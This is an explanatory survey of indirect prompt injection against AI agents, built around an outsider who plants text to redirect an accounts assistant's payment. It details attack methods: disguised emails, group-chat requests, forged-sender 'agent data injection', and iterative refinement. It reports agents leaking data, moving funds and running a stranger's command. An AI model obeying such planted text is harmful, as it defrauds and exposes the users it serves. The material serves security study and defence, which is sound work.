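# The grey-box attacker in indirect prompt injection against deployed AI agents

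## What is an indirect prompt injection, and what does an attacker model state?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes instructions into an email, web page or other document that the software reads while doing a task for someone else. If the attack succeeds, the model follows these instructions as though its user had given them. The attacker never logs in to the system and does not need to exchange messages with it.

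The attack matters most for AI agents, because agents can act as well as answer. An agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. A tool is a piece of software, such as a function that searches a mailbox. Anyone who tests an agent against this attack has to make assumptions about the attacker. An attacker model states what the attacker is assumed to want, know, and be able to write to, test in advance and spend. For example, a grey-box attacker model assumes that the attacker knows the general design of a system but sees neither its prompts nor the language model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up).

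An accounts clerk might have an AI assistant that reads the clerk's mail, the team chat and a shared document store, and that can send email and prepare payments. An outsider wants to change one supplier's bank details so that the next payment the assistant prepares for that supplier has the outsider's account number.

### The agent loop

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to prepare the payments due this week. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent, and an accounts assistant would run much the same one. A program around the model, called the harness, first assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model receives as input. It contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a description of each available tool, and then the clerk's request. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a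 final answer or a request to call a tool.

Here the model would probably generate a tool call to search the mailbox for unpaid invoices. The harness runs the search, appends the results to the prompt and sends it back to the model. The model may then call a tool to retrieve the supplier's record from the document store, and after that another to draft a payment. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the clerk instead of another tool call.

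The prompt mostly grows as the agent works. In the agent that Bolin describes, each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and when the user sends a new message, the earlier conversation stays in the prompt along with its tool results. The harness replaces this text with a shorter version only when it nears the model's length limit. So an email that the assistant opened in its second step is normally still in the prompt when the model fills in an account number in the sixth.

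### One sequence of tokens

A model receives these materials as one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments into which software cuts text. OpenAI's guide to the message format of its gpt-oss models gives a complete example in which a user asks about the weather. The standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its tool call and the returned temperature form a single string. Special marker tokens show where each message starts and stops, and a short header gives the message's role.

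That format ranks the roles from highest to lowest authority: system, developer (where most people's "system prompt" goes), user, assistant and tool. An outsider's email reaches the accounts assistant as tool output, which ranks lowest, so the assistant should treat it as information and never as instructions.

The model's architecture does not enforce this. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only the markers separate a user's request from the contents of an email, and that the same computation processes both. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

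Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection may understate the problem. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database engine treats commands and data differently, so programmers can pass it a stranger's text in a form that it will never execute. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so there is no equivalent place to put a barrier between commands and data. David C prefers to think of the model as a deputy that people can always confuse, because it holds privileges and someone without them may persuade it to use them.

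Developers train models to respect role markers, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the style of a text can override its markers inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical web text in each role's markers and trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was wrapped in user markers.

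That case study used one conversation and one fairly small model, but Ye and colleagues also tested agents. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This correlation could have another cause, but in a related test they reworded planted text that imitated the model's reasoning, keeping the argument and removing the style, and success fell from 61% to 10%. This is a problem for the accounts assistant, because a request to redirect a payment is routine from a manager but alarming from a stranger, and the model seems to distinguish the two partly by how the request sounds.

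### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

People use "prompt injection" to mean different things. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, used it to mean mixing trusted and untrusted content in one context (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). Many people now use it to mean tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, which Willison calls jailbreaking and considers a different problem.

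*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's security team, classifies prompt injections by who supplies the text. In a direct injection, the end user deliberately gives the model malicious input. The paper treats a jailbreak as a direct injection that aims to get past the model's safety rules. An indirect injection sits in outside data that the model later retrieves. NIST also classifies jailbreaks as direct attacks. Willison called that a misclassification in January 2024, when writing about an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy.

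The dispute does not concern indirect injection. A clerk who coaxes the assistant into writing something its developer has forbidden is jailbreaking it. If the clerk types an instruction meant to override the developer's payment limit, that is direct injection. An outsider who puts instructions for the assistant in an invoice is attempting indirect injection, and the clerk is the victim rather than the attacker. NIST also stresses that a third party mounts the attack and that the harm often falls on the system's own user.

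Training a model to refuse harmful requests is therefore not enough to prevent these attacks. Shi and colleagues observe that even a perfectly safe model could obey an injection, because the injected instruction may look legitimate. For example, an instruction to update an account number is an attack only because of who gave it.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. Greshake and colleagues showed that once an application retrieves outside text, an attacker can reach other people's systems remotely. They demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications of their own. They classified the threats by the harm done, from data theft and fraud to self-spreading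 malware and loss of service, because they expected techniques to change faster than harms.

They also wrote that this attack requires less skill and money than older attacks on language models, and almost no knowledge of the model. An attacker might only have to state a goal and leave the model to work out the steps. They were describing systems from early 2023, some of which applied no input filtering to retrieved text, so the claim may not hold for later systems.

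### The attack in symbols

Shi and colleagues write the decisive step of the loop, when the planted text is already in the prompt, as

y = M(combine(x_user, d_priv, x_adv))

- M is the model.
- x_user is what the user wrote, here the clerk's request to prepare the week's payments.
- d_priv is private information in the prompt, whether the agent has just retrieved it or it came up earlier in the conversation. For the clerk this would be invoices, supplier records and other people's mail.
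- x_adv is the injection, the attacker's planted text.
- "combine" is the operation that lays these pieces out, with the system prompt and the role markers, as one sequence.
- y is the model's output, which may be a tool call.

The attacker chooses only x_adv. Hofer and colleagues show this with a more compact notation, x = C(x_fixed, x_adv), where x_fixed contains the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions. Much of what an attacker may or may not know about a target is in x_fixed.

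The Gemini team built its notation around data theft. An attack counts as successful if y contains a working call to a function that sends d_priv to the attacker. The team also tested injections that trigger financial transactions, but the published report omits the details. In the accounts case, success would mean a draft payment to the chosen supplier containing the outsider's account number, and d_priv would be the surrounding context, which the outsider has to write for without seeing.

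### The five parts of an attacker model

Papers describe attackers under various headings, often "goals, knowledge and capabilities". For indirect injection, five parts are enough to describe the attacker: their goal, write access, knowledge, chance to test the attack beforehand, and budget.

The goal has to be specific enough to check, such as getting the outsider's account number into a draft payment. A goal like "misuse the assistant" is too vague. *ToxicRAG* (2026) attacks retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a document store and add the best matches to the model's input. It defines its goal as a list of questions, each paired with the wrong answer the attacker wants the system to give.

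Write access, which NIST calls resource control, is the ability to alter something that the model will read at runtime. The limits on this access matter as much as whether the attacker has it. The attacker in *ToxicRAG* can add one document for each target question but cannot edit or delete anything already in the store. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lets its attacker write only through legitimate routes such as product reviews and support tickets. The outsider in the accounts case can certainly email the clerk, but getting text into the team chat or the document store would take more work.

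An attacker may know some parts of a system but not others. Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole system design, including prompt templates and tool schemas (each tool's name, arguments and description as the model sees them). They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. They then independently vary the attacker's access to the model and knowledge of the particular instance, such as the exact task and file names. At the other extreme, the attacker in *MIRAGE* (2025) doesn't know the document collection, the retriever, the model, the system prompt or even the topics that users ask about. Both papers use the term "black-box", but Hofer and colleagues apply it only to the model, while *MIRAGE* applies it to nearly everything, so readers can learn little from the term alone about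 what an attacker knows.

Rehearsal means trying the attack before using it. In the Gemini evaluation, the attacker can query the model while writing the injection and see how it responds. The attacker in *ToxicRAG* never sees the victim system's output and has to test drafts on a substitute. The outsider who emails the clerk is closer to the *ToxicRAG* attacker, able to rent a model and set up a mock inbox but not to see how the clerk's own assistant responds. Practising on the live target could also expose the attack. David C expects most attackers to have to hone their attacks, and notes that failed tool calls could give a defender early warning.

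The budget is the limit on the attacker's resources, including planted documents, queries, computing time and money. *MIRAGE* allows one planted document, while some earlier work allowed several. Shi and colleagues count queries to the target model, which add up quickly because each step of their search tests a candidate injection on 25 to 50 simulated conversations.

### Attack success rate

Once these parts are fixed, a test can measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes it over 629 cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. A program then inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to check whether the goal was met. In the banking suite, which resembles the clerk's situation, one user task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker's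 goal is to get as much money as possible sent to their own account. The benchmark separately records how often the agent still finishes the user's task correctly, since an agent that does nothing would also have an attack success rate of zero.

The success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes try several attacks on a case and count it as a success if any of them works, which models an attacker who picks the best attack for each case. Shi and colleagues test the injections from each search method on conversations not used in the search, and report only the highest rate among the methods. Against a Gemini 2.0 model without defences, that highest rate exceeded 70% in every data-theft scenario they report. They also assume that the agent always reads the planted text, which is the worst case for retrieval. If the clerk's assistant opened only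 half of the outsider's emails, an injection that works 70% of the time when read would work on about 35% of the emails sent.

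## What does the grey-box attacker know, and what is hidden?

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attackers by how much they know about their target. White-box attackers know everything, including the training data and the model's architecture. Researchers study them mainly to see how a system holds up in the worst case. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about the system, although they may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for the range of attacks in between.

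NIST has not revised these definitions. In November 2026 its web page for the taxonomy still offered the March 2025 edition. The page also had a note about a corrected PDF from April 2025, which updated the authors' affiliations and the text descriptions of the figures, and a June 2025 note about an error in the preliminary pages.

NIST defines the three levels of attacker knowledge for predictive models, such as image classifiers, and all its examples of grey-box knowledge concern those models. An attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, know both but not the training data, or have data similar to the training data. NIST later applies the levels to generative AI without adding examples, so the definitions do not mention system prompts, tools or a user's request.

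Grey-box attackers differ widely in what they know. One might be an outsider who emails the accounts clerk and has some idea of what the clerk's assistant does, but can't see its prompts or weights. Another might have stolen the model's weights and lack only its training data. The thief could compute gradients and use them to search for an effective injection, which the outsider cannot do.

NIST also separates what attackers know from what they can do, which includes querying the model. Some services return only text, while others also return the probability of each token or let the caller adjust how the model selects tokens.

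### Other meanings of "grey-box"

In Google DeepMind's Gemini report, Shi and colleagues use "grey-box" to describe a kind of query access. Their black-box attacker sees only the model's final output while writing an injection. Their grey-box attacker also has information such as the model's output probabilities or a way to approximate them. They consider this access realistic because attackers can often approximate the probabilities indirectly.

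The probabilities help because most early drafts of an injection fail. Suppose a small edit raises the chance of the attacker's desired tool call from 1% to 3%. An attacker who sees only outputs will usually see both drafts fail and won't learn that the edit helped. If the attacker can also see the probability p of that tool call, they can score each draft by −log p, see the score fall from about 4.6 to 3.5, and know to keep the edit. The outsider in the accounts case has no such score for the clerk's own assistant.

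*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers on agent security, defines the grey-box attacker differently. Its attacker has partial inside information, such as architectural designs, logs or documentation, and could be a supply-chain partner or a compromised insider with limited authority. A contractor who helped install the accounts assistant would fit this description, but the outsider, who has never seen a log, would not. The review lists prompt injection among the attacks that work with black-box access alone.

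*Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about direct injection, defines "grey-box" more loosely. Its grey-box attacker cannot access the model's parameters but can observe its responses, while its black-box attacker can only send inputs. An attacker who sees only the model's final answers is therefore grey-box by this definition but black-box by that of Shi and colleagues.

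*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" to describe a kind of fuzzing, not an attacker. Fuzzing tests software by running it on many randomly altered inputs. A grey-box fuzzer adds light monitoring inside the program and keeps any input that triggers new behaviour as a starting point for further alterations. Ordinary fuzzers count behaviour as new when the program takes a branch in its code that no earlier input reached. Zhang and colleagues explain that this works badly for agents, because an agent may run the same code to read a file as to overwrite one, although the two actions have very different consequences.

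VeriGrey instead records the sequence of tools the agent calls. If an injection produces a new sequence, VeriGrey keeps that injection and varies it further, even if the attack failed. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4.1, VeriGrey was 33% more effective than a black-box baseline at finding injection vulnerabilities. Part of this gain comes from rewriting injections so that the planted task looks like a necessary step in the user's task. The monitoring also contributes, since VeriGrey found clearly fewer vulnerabilities when Zhang and colleagues switched the monitoring off.

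The person running VeriGrey is a defender, such as the agent's developer, who can repeat the same user task as often as needed and read every tool call. Zhang and colleagues define the attacker as someone who controls an outside resource, such as a website or a third-party tool, but cannot touch the agent itself. They do not specify what this attacker knows. The 33% therefore measures what a developer gains from the monitoring and the rewriting together, and we cannot infer from it how much an outsider gains from reading the product's manual.

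### A list instead of a label

This confusion is older than AI agents. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) complained that researchers often used the same term, whether white-box, grey-box, black-box or "no-box", for slightly different assumptions. They were studying defences against small alterations that make a classifier mislabel an image.

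Athalye and colleagues listed what a defender might reveal or keep secret, rather than redefining the vocabulary again. The list covers the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and training data, any randomness when the model is used, and whether the attacker may query the model and what kind of output it returns. They then judged each defence by the assumptions its designers had stated. Of nine defences from one 2018 conference, they broke six completely and one partially. Because the attacks kept to those assumptions, nobody could object that they relied on knowledge the defence was never meant to withstand.

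An agent needs a different list from a standalone model, because much of what matters lies outside the model. Ten items cover most of it: the product, the model family, the tool names, the tool schemas, the defence, the user's name, the user's request, the system prompt, the weights and the private data. The grey-box attacker may have, lack or be able to guess each one.

### Product, model and tools

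The outsider in the accounts case knows which assistant the clerk's company uses, or at least what kind of assistant it is. For some products, that is enough to find out how the assistant works. The code for Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, for example, is on GitHub, where anyone can read it. For a closed product, the outsider would have the vendor's documentation and perhaps a trial account.

The attacker can guess the model family. A vendor may advertise that its assistant runs on Claude or GPT without giving the version, and may later change it. The attacker can use the guess in the injection by addressing the model by name. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested this with right and wrong names and found that a wrong name lowered the success rate only slightly.

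The outsider knows roughly what tools the assistant has, and may know their names if the product is well documented. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, defines two attackers and assumes that even the weaker one knows the tools' names and how the agent generally behaves. But a company can also add its own tools. Many agents support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting third-party tools, and the payment tool in the accounts case might use it to connect to the company's bookkeeping software. The outsider would then know that the assistant can prepare payments, but not the tool's name.

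An attacker can easily guess the outline of a tool's schema, but the exact schema is harder to know. A tool that drafts payments has to accept a payee, an account number and an amount, but unless the schema is public, the attacker cannot tell whether the developer labelled the account number "iban", "account" or "recipient". Hofer and colleagues give their attacker the exact schemas. Knowing them may make little difference in practice, because the model can turn an ordinary sentence into a correctly formed tool call.

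### The defence

The term "grey-box" does not specify whether the attacker knows the defence. NIST includes knowledge of defences in its white-box definition, while Shaw treats it separately and distinguishes a static attacker from an adaptive one. Neither knows the user's request, the system prompt or the weights. Only the adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and writes injections to evade it. Shaw holds that any claim of robustness should be based on results against the adaptive attacker.

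Shaw also states that the attacker cannot observe how the defender has configured the defence, so the adaptive attacker presumably knows the method but not its settings. In the accounts case, the outsider might learn from the vendor's documentation that a second model compares each payment with the clerk's request, but this would not reveal the second model's instructions or the confidence threshold for blocking a payment.

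Each test involving the accounts outsider should therefore specify what the outsider knows about the defence. The outsider is an adaptive attacker if they have read the documentation closely, but a static one if they send the same injection to a thousand companies.

### The user and the request

The outsider almost certainly knows the clerk's name, since they need the clerk's address to send the email. An attacker who plants text on a public web page knows much less, because agents working for thousands of strangers may read the page.

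The outsider does not see the clerk's request but can guess what sort of request it will be, since someone in accounts will regularly ask for help with invoices and payments. The Gemini report is inconsistent about whether the attacker knows the request. In its description of the attack, the adversary does not know the user's earlier interactions with the model, but in its list of capabilities, the adversary may know the request. Its worked example depends on the attacker knowing that the user regularly asks for a summary of unread emails. The attacker then sends a malicious email for the agent to find. An outsider could plausibly know this habit without knowing the user's exact request.

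The user's request affects what kind of attack an injection is. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues that prompt injection is a family of attacks whose security properties depend on the user's task and the system's context as well as on the planted instruction. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow attacks, in which the agent has to call a tool that the user's task does not require, from data-flow attacks. In a data-flow attack, the agent calls only tools that it needs anyway, and the attacker changes the inputs to those tools.

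When the outsider sends the email, they do not know which of the two attacks it will become, because that depends on what the clerk asks the assistant to do. If the clerk asks it to prepare this week's payments, the injection only has to change an account number in a payment the assistant was already going to draft. If the clerk asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the same injection has to make the assistant open the payment tool when the clerk has not asked for a payment. He et al. consider data-flow attacks, like the first, harder to stop, because restricting the agent to the tools its task requires does not help.

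### System prompt, weights and private data

The outsider can guess the gist of the system prompt but does not know its exact wording or any rules specific to this company. The prompt probably says that the assistant works for an accounts department, and it may set a payment limit or require the clerk's approval. In *TopicAttack* (2025), the attacker does not know the system's role markers either, so the attack uses invented ones. The markers for some models are public, however, including those OpenAI has published for its gpt-oss models.

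An attacker can't get the weights if the assistant runs on a closed model. If it runs on an open-weight model, anyone can download them, and the attacker only has to work out which model the company chose. An outsider who guessed correctly could compute gradients on an exact copy while still knowing nothing about the system prompt or the clerk's request. This attacker would be white-box with respect to the model but close to black-box with respect to the rest of the system, so neither label alone describes them well.

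The outsider does not know the private data in the prompt, such as the contents of the invoices and supplier records, though Shi and colleagues give their attacker partial knowledge of the types of data the agent might retrieve and the tool calls it might make. Likewise, the outsider can expect the prompt to contain account numbers without knowing whose they are. An outsider who had once received a genuine invoice from the supplier would know more, including its layout and the usual amounts.

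The outsider also knows the full text of the email that carries the injection, because they wrote it. The attacker in *TopicAttack* similarly knows the harmless text into which the injection will go, but not the user's request. Since a system normally retrieves text related to the request, the attacker can use the text's topic as a clue to what the user asked.

### Attackers in published papers

Published papers combine these items in different ways. The comparison also includes the attacker from *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), who improves an injection over repeated attempts. The last column of the table shows whether the attacker can watch the target respond. This is query access rather than knowledge, but it determines how much the attacker can find out.

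| Attacker | Knows | Does not know | Sees the target respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TopicAttack* | The harmless text around the injection | Model, system prompt, defence, role markers, user's request | Not granted |
| Chen and colleagues | The one data source that the attacker controls | System prompt, user's request, weights | Yes, including tool calls and their results |
| He and colleagues, "realistic" | Nothing specific to the target | Architecture, defence, user's request | No |
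| He and colleagues, "adaptive" | The whole agent system, the defence, the user's request | No item withheld | Yes, including feedback from the defence |
| Hofer and colleagues | System design, including prompt templates and tool schemas | Varies by test: access to the model, exact task, file names | Automated attacks receive feedback on earlier attempts |
| Shaw, static | Tool names, the agent's general behaviour | Defence, user's request, system prompt, weights | Not granted |
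| Shaw, adaptive | As above, plus the defence | User's request, system prompt, weights | Not granted |

Shaw's static attacker is the closest match to the outsider in the accounts case. Both know what the agent is for and which tools it has, and neither can see the prompts or the weights. *TopicAttack* assumes the attacker knows less, on the grounds that most developers do not publish such details. That seems right for system prompts but less so for tools, because a vendor has to tell customers what its assistant can do.

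Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker has the prompt templates, which the outsider would not. In their automated attacks, a language model writes the injections. For one type of attack, the model must write a reusable wrapper meant to work with any attacker goal.

The two attackers in *AttriGuard* are much further apart. The "realistic" one knows nothing about the agent's architecture and has to write injections that might work on any system. The "adaptive" one knows everything and watches the agent run. *AttriGuard* concedes that such an attacker is unlikely in the real world and includes it as a stress test. The accounts outsider falls between the two because they know the product and its tools but not the clerk's request. Neither test directly measures how well the defence would work against this outsider.

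The black-box label in *IterInject* is misleading, because in one respect its attacker has much better information than the grey-box outsider. Chen and colleagues withhold the system prompt, the user's request and the weights, but they let the attacker observe the agent's visible trajectory, which they write as a sequence of tool calls and their results. For the accounts assistant, those results would include the invoices and supplier records that the outsider is not supposed to see, and the calls would soon make the clerk's request obvious.

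*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) gives a formal reason why these attackers cannot always be arranged on a single scale from weak to strong. The paper, which studies image classifiers, ranks one piece of information above another if an attacker who has the first could efficiently compute the second. A model's weights rank above its output scores because anyone with the weights can run the model, and the scores rank above the predicted label because the label is the one with the highest score. If neither piece of information can be efficiently computed from the other, neither ranks above the other, so the ranking is a partial order.

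The same test works for agents. A tool's schema includes its name, so an attacker who has the schemas also has the names. But knowing the defence does not reveal what the agent is doing at a given moment, and watching the agent may not reveal the defence. Shaw's adaptive attacker knows the defence but cannot watch the agent, and the reverse is true of the attacker in *IterInject*, so neither is simply stronger.

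Fenaux and Kerschbaum also surveyed attacks on image classifiers to see which information helped most. Information about the model had a disproportionate effect, as most researchers expected. But attacks made without it were almost as potent when the attacker knew about the training data or the training process. If something similar holds for agents, an outsider who lacks the weights and the system prompt but knows how the agent usually works could be more dangerous than the word "grey-box" suggests.

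## How can the attacker get text in front of the agent?

The clerk's assistant reads mail, chat messages, files from the company's document store and the clerk's requests. An attacker could use any of these channels, but they differ in who can write to them and in how much the agent trusts what it reads there.

Part of that trust comes from the company's policy. *The Devil is in the Context* uses "source label" for the trust status that a system assigns to a source. In its example, the system treats an email containing a malicious instruction as untrusted when it comes from someone outside the organisation, but as trusted when an employee sends it. Some defences restrict only what untrusted text can make an agent do, so they could stop the outsider's email but not the employee's.

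The rest comes from the role the harness gives the text in the prompt, since a user's message outranks tool output regardless of the company's policy on the person who wrote the text.

### Success rates by channel

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) measured how much the channel matters. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a live virtual machine with working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a wallet holding a little cryptocurrency. The attacker had five goals, such as sending a summary of the inbox to a stranger, transferring cryptocurrency or turning off the firewall. The researchers combined seven channels, twelve attack techniques and the five goals into 169 workable cases, and tried them with five models. They counted an attack as a success only if the planted text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

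| Model | Group chat: WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack (15 cases) | Email (50) | Local document (50) | Public tutorial page (50) | Code repository (4) | All channels (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 0% | 100% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 0% | 100% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 27.8% |
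| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 20% | 100% | 29.6% |

Every group-chat attack worked, although these were the crudest in the benchmark. The attacker posted the request in the group and addressed it to the agent, while the email, document and tutorial attacks used ten different disguises, such as a fake approval record. Group chat accounts for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Without it, the overall attack success rate on that model would fall from 10.7% to about 2%, so the totals in the last column depend heavily on how many cases each channel contributes.

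The repository attacks are a different kind of threat because the model does not have to follow any planted instruction. The agent installs a software package, and the package's own code does the damage. There were also only four of these attacks.

Local documents were more dangerous than email for four of the five models, perhaps because of what the user asked for. In the email cases, the user told the agent to check the five latest emails and reply. In the document cases, the user told it to complete every item on a to-do list, and the attacker had added an item, so an agent that carried it out was doing something close to what the user requested. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the user also told the agent to follow the steps in the tutorial, and four of the models never fell for the attack there. Zhao and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so some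 of the smaller differences could be chance.

### Email from outsiders

Email is the easiest channel for the outsider to reach, because anyone who has the clerk's address can write to the clerk's inbox, but the text arrives with little authority. OpenClaw adds emails to the prompt as tool output, and a company that labels its sources would normally mark mail from external addresses as untrusted. But the company can't have the assistant ignore such mail, because it contains the invoices.

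The outsider also has to make the email look like part of the clerk's normal work. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested emails that appeared to come from trusted senders and found that they need a plausible sender, routine language, a close connection to what the user is doing and no conflict with other files in the workspace. Email attacks on Kimi K2.5 running on OpenClaw succeeded 60% of the time in ClawSafety and 6% of the time in LivePI.

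The sender's identity probably explains only part of this tenfold gap. Wei and colleagues refined their attacks over several rounds, and the agent encountered each one only after more than 40 turns of legitimate work. They had also built the workspace themselves, so they could fit each email to its named colleagues and current projects, which an outsider would struggle to do.

The accounts outsider can pose as the supplier more easily than as a colleague, because suppliers normally write from external addresses and do sometimes change banks. The outsider needs to know the supplier's name, and having seen one of its invoices would help.

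An email can usually be as long as the outsider needs, but they control little besides its subject and body. The mail service fills in the sender's address and the message's ID. The outsider cannot alter earlier emails from the real supplier, or correct their own email after sending it. Timing also matters, because if the clerk asks only about the five latest emails, as the user did in LivePI, the assistant may never open an older one.

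### Messages from colleagues

A message can appear to come from a colleague for several reasons, and each puts the attacker in a different position.

An attacker who has stolen a colleague's password can write as that colleague, so every message gets the internal label. They can also read the colleague's old messages and learn who approves payments and how people phrase such requests. They then know most of what the outsider has to guess when writing an email. The main limit is time, since the account's owner may notice the messages and the company can then lock the account.

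The trusted-sender emails in ClawSafety are the closest test of this position. Averaged over seven combinations of model and agent framework, they succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 38.4% for web pages and 69.4% for "skill files", which hold standing procedures for the agent to follow. Wei and colleagues interpret these differences as a gradient of trust, but the order of the channels depends on the agent framework. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OpenClaw, attacks succeeded more often through skill files than through email (55% against 45%), while on another framework, Nanobot, the same model was more vulnerable to email (62.5% against 50%).

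A malicious insider has the same label without stealing anything. An insider who works in accounts knows the payment routine and may use the same assistant every day. That would give them query access, which the grey-box outsider lacks, so they could rehearse an attack on the real system. But their messages carry their own name, which makes the insider easy to identify afterwards. *The Devil is in the Context* points out that source labels cannot deal with insiders, so a system still needs something that judges the message itself. It also stresses that a trusted label does not authorise every instruction. For example, a colleague's request to change an account number still has to fit the clerk's task and the company's rules.

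The attacker can be a guest in a shared channel, such as a contractor invited to one of the company's Slack conversations. The guest can read that conversation and learn names and current business from it, but cannot see the clerk's mail. This position was the most effective one in LivePI, though a guest would seem to deserve less trust than an employee. The attacks worked even from an account that had never paired with OpenClaw and could not message it privately.

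Zhao and colleagues found the main cause in OpenClaw's code. When anyone in the group addressed the agent, OpenClaw added the message to the prompt with the role "user", the same role as the owner's messages. It gave tool results a separate role. OpenClaw restricted some tools to the owner, but the model still had no reliable way to tell a guest's request from the owner's. By default, OpenClaw also accepted messages from any member of the group.

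The 100% success rate is therefore evidence only about this way of connecting an agent to a chat. If the clerk's assistant fetched Slack messages with a search tool, the guest's words would reach the model as tool output. Everyone else in the channel can also see the guest's attack, but that may not help if the agent acts within seconds.

### Forged senders and agent data injection

An attacker can also impersonate a colleague without access to any colleague's account. The older method is to forge the address in the email's "From" line, which mail servers can often detect. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the sender's real address in place and misleads the model instead.

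A mail tool returns each email to the model as a record with labelled fields, such as the sender, subject and body. The mail service supplies the sender, so the agent can normally rely on that field, but the attacker writes the body. In an agent data injection, the attacker formats part of the body to look like a second record with a different sender, such as the finance manager. Ordinary software still parses this as one email because it applies exact rules about where each field ends. The model works only from the text, so it may treat the record as two emails.

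Choi and colleagues express the difference from an ordinary injection in symbols. They write I for the instructions in the prompt, D_T for trusted data such as the sender field, D_U for untrusted data such as the body, and D_A for the attacker's text. The attacker always adds D_A to D_U. An instruction injection succeeds if the model behaves as though D_A were part of I:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U‖D_A)) ≈ LLM(I‖D_A, (D_T, D_U))

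An agent data injection succeeds if the model behaves as though D_A were part of D_T:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U‖D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T‖D_A, D_U))

In the second case, the agent continues with the user's task but relies on false information. Suppose the clerk has sensibly told the assistant to accept new bank details only from the finance manager. The assistant may follow this rule and still pay the outsider if it is misled about who sent the details.

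The researchers confirmed the forged-sender attack on ChatGPT and Claude with access to email. When the user asked who had sent a message, the agents named the false sender. The researchers also connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to Slack. An ordinary member of the workspace posted a message containing a second message, made to look as if it came from the channel's administrator. The agent's summary attributed the fake message to the administrator.

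In these email and Slack demonstrations, the agents attributed text to the wrong source but took no harmful actions. In a test on coding agents, however, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all ran a stranger's command. The user had asked the agent to apply the fix that a software project's maintainer had suggested, and the stranger had posted a comment on the project's page that contained a fake maintainer comment. The agents asked the user for approval first, but Claude Code's approval message described the command as the maintainer's suggestion, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

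Choi and colleagues also compared instruction injections with agent data injections on a modified version of AgentDojo, using GPT-5.2. Without added defences, 0.2% of the 935 instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the 108 data injections. The instruction injections came from the existing benchmark and the data injections were new, so the gap may partly reflect how well developers had prepared the model for known attacks. A filter trained to spot injections flagged 326 of the instruction injections and none of the data injections. The only defence that stopped every data injection strictly tracked the origin of each piece of information, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

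ClawSafety offers some independent evidence that statements can succeed where commands fail. It tested three differently worded injections in web pages that otherwise looked the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the commands against other sources but accepted the plain statements. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule.

Unlike an ordinary injection, this attack requires the attacker to know the format in which the agent receives its data. If the agent is open source or runs on the user's own computer, the attacker can find the format by reading the source code or the tool output, or by reverse-engineering the program. ChatGPT and Claude build their email records on their providers' servers, so Choi and colleagues had to prompt the models into revealing the format, which they note is not guaranteed to work.

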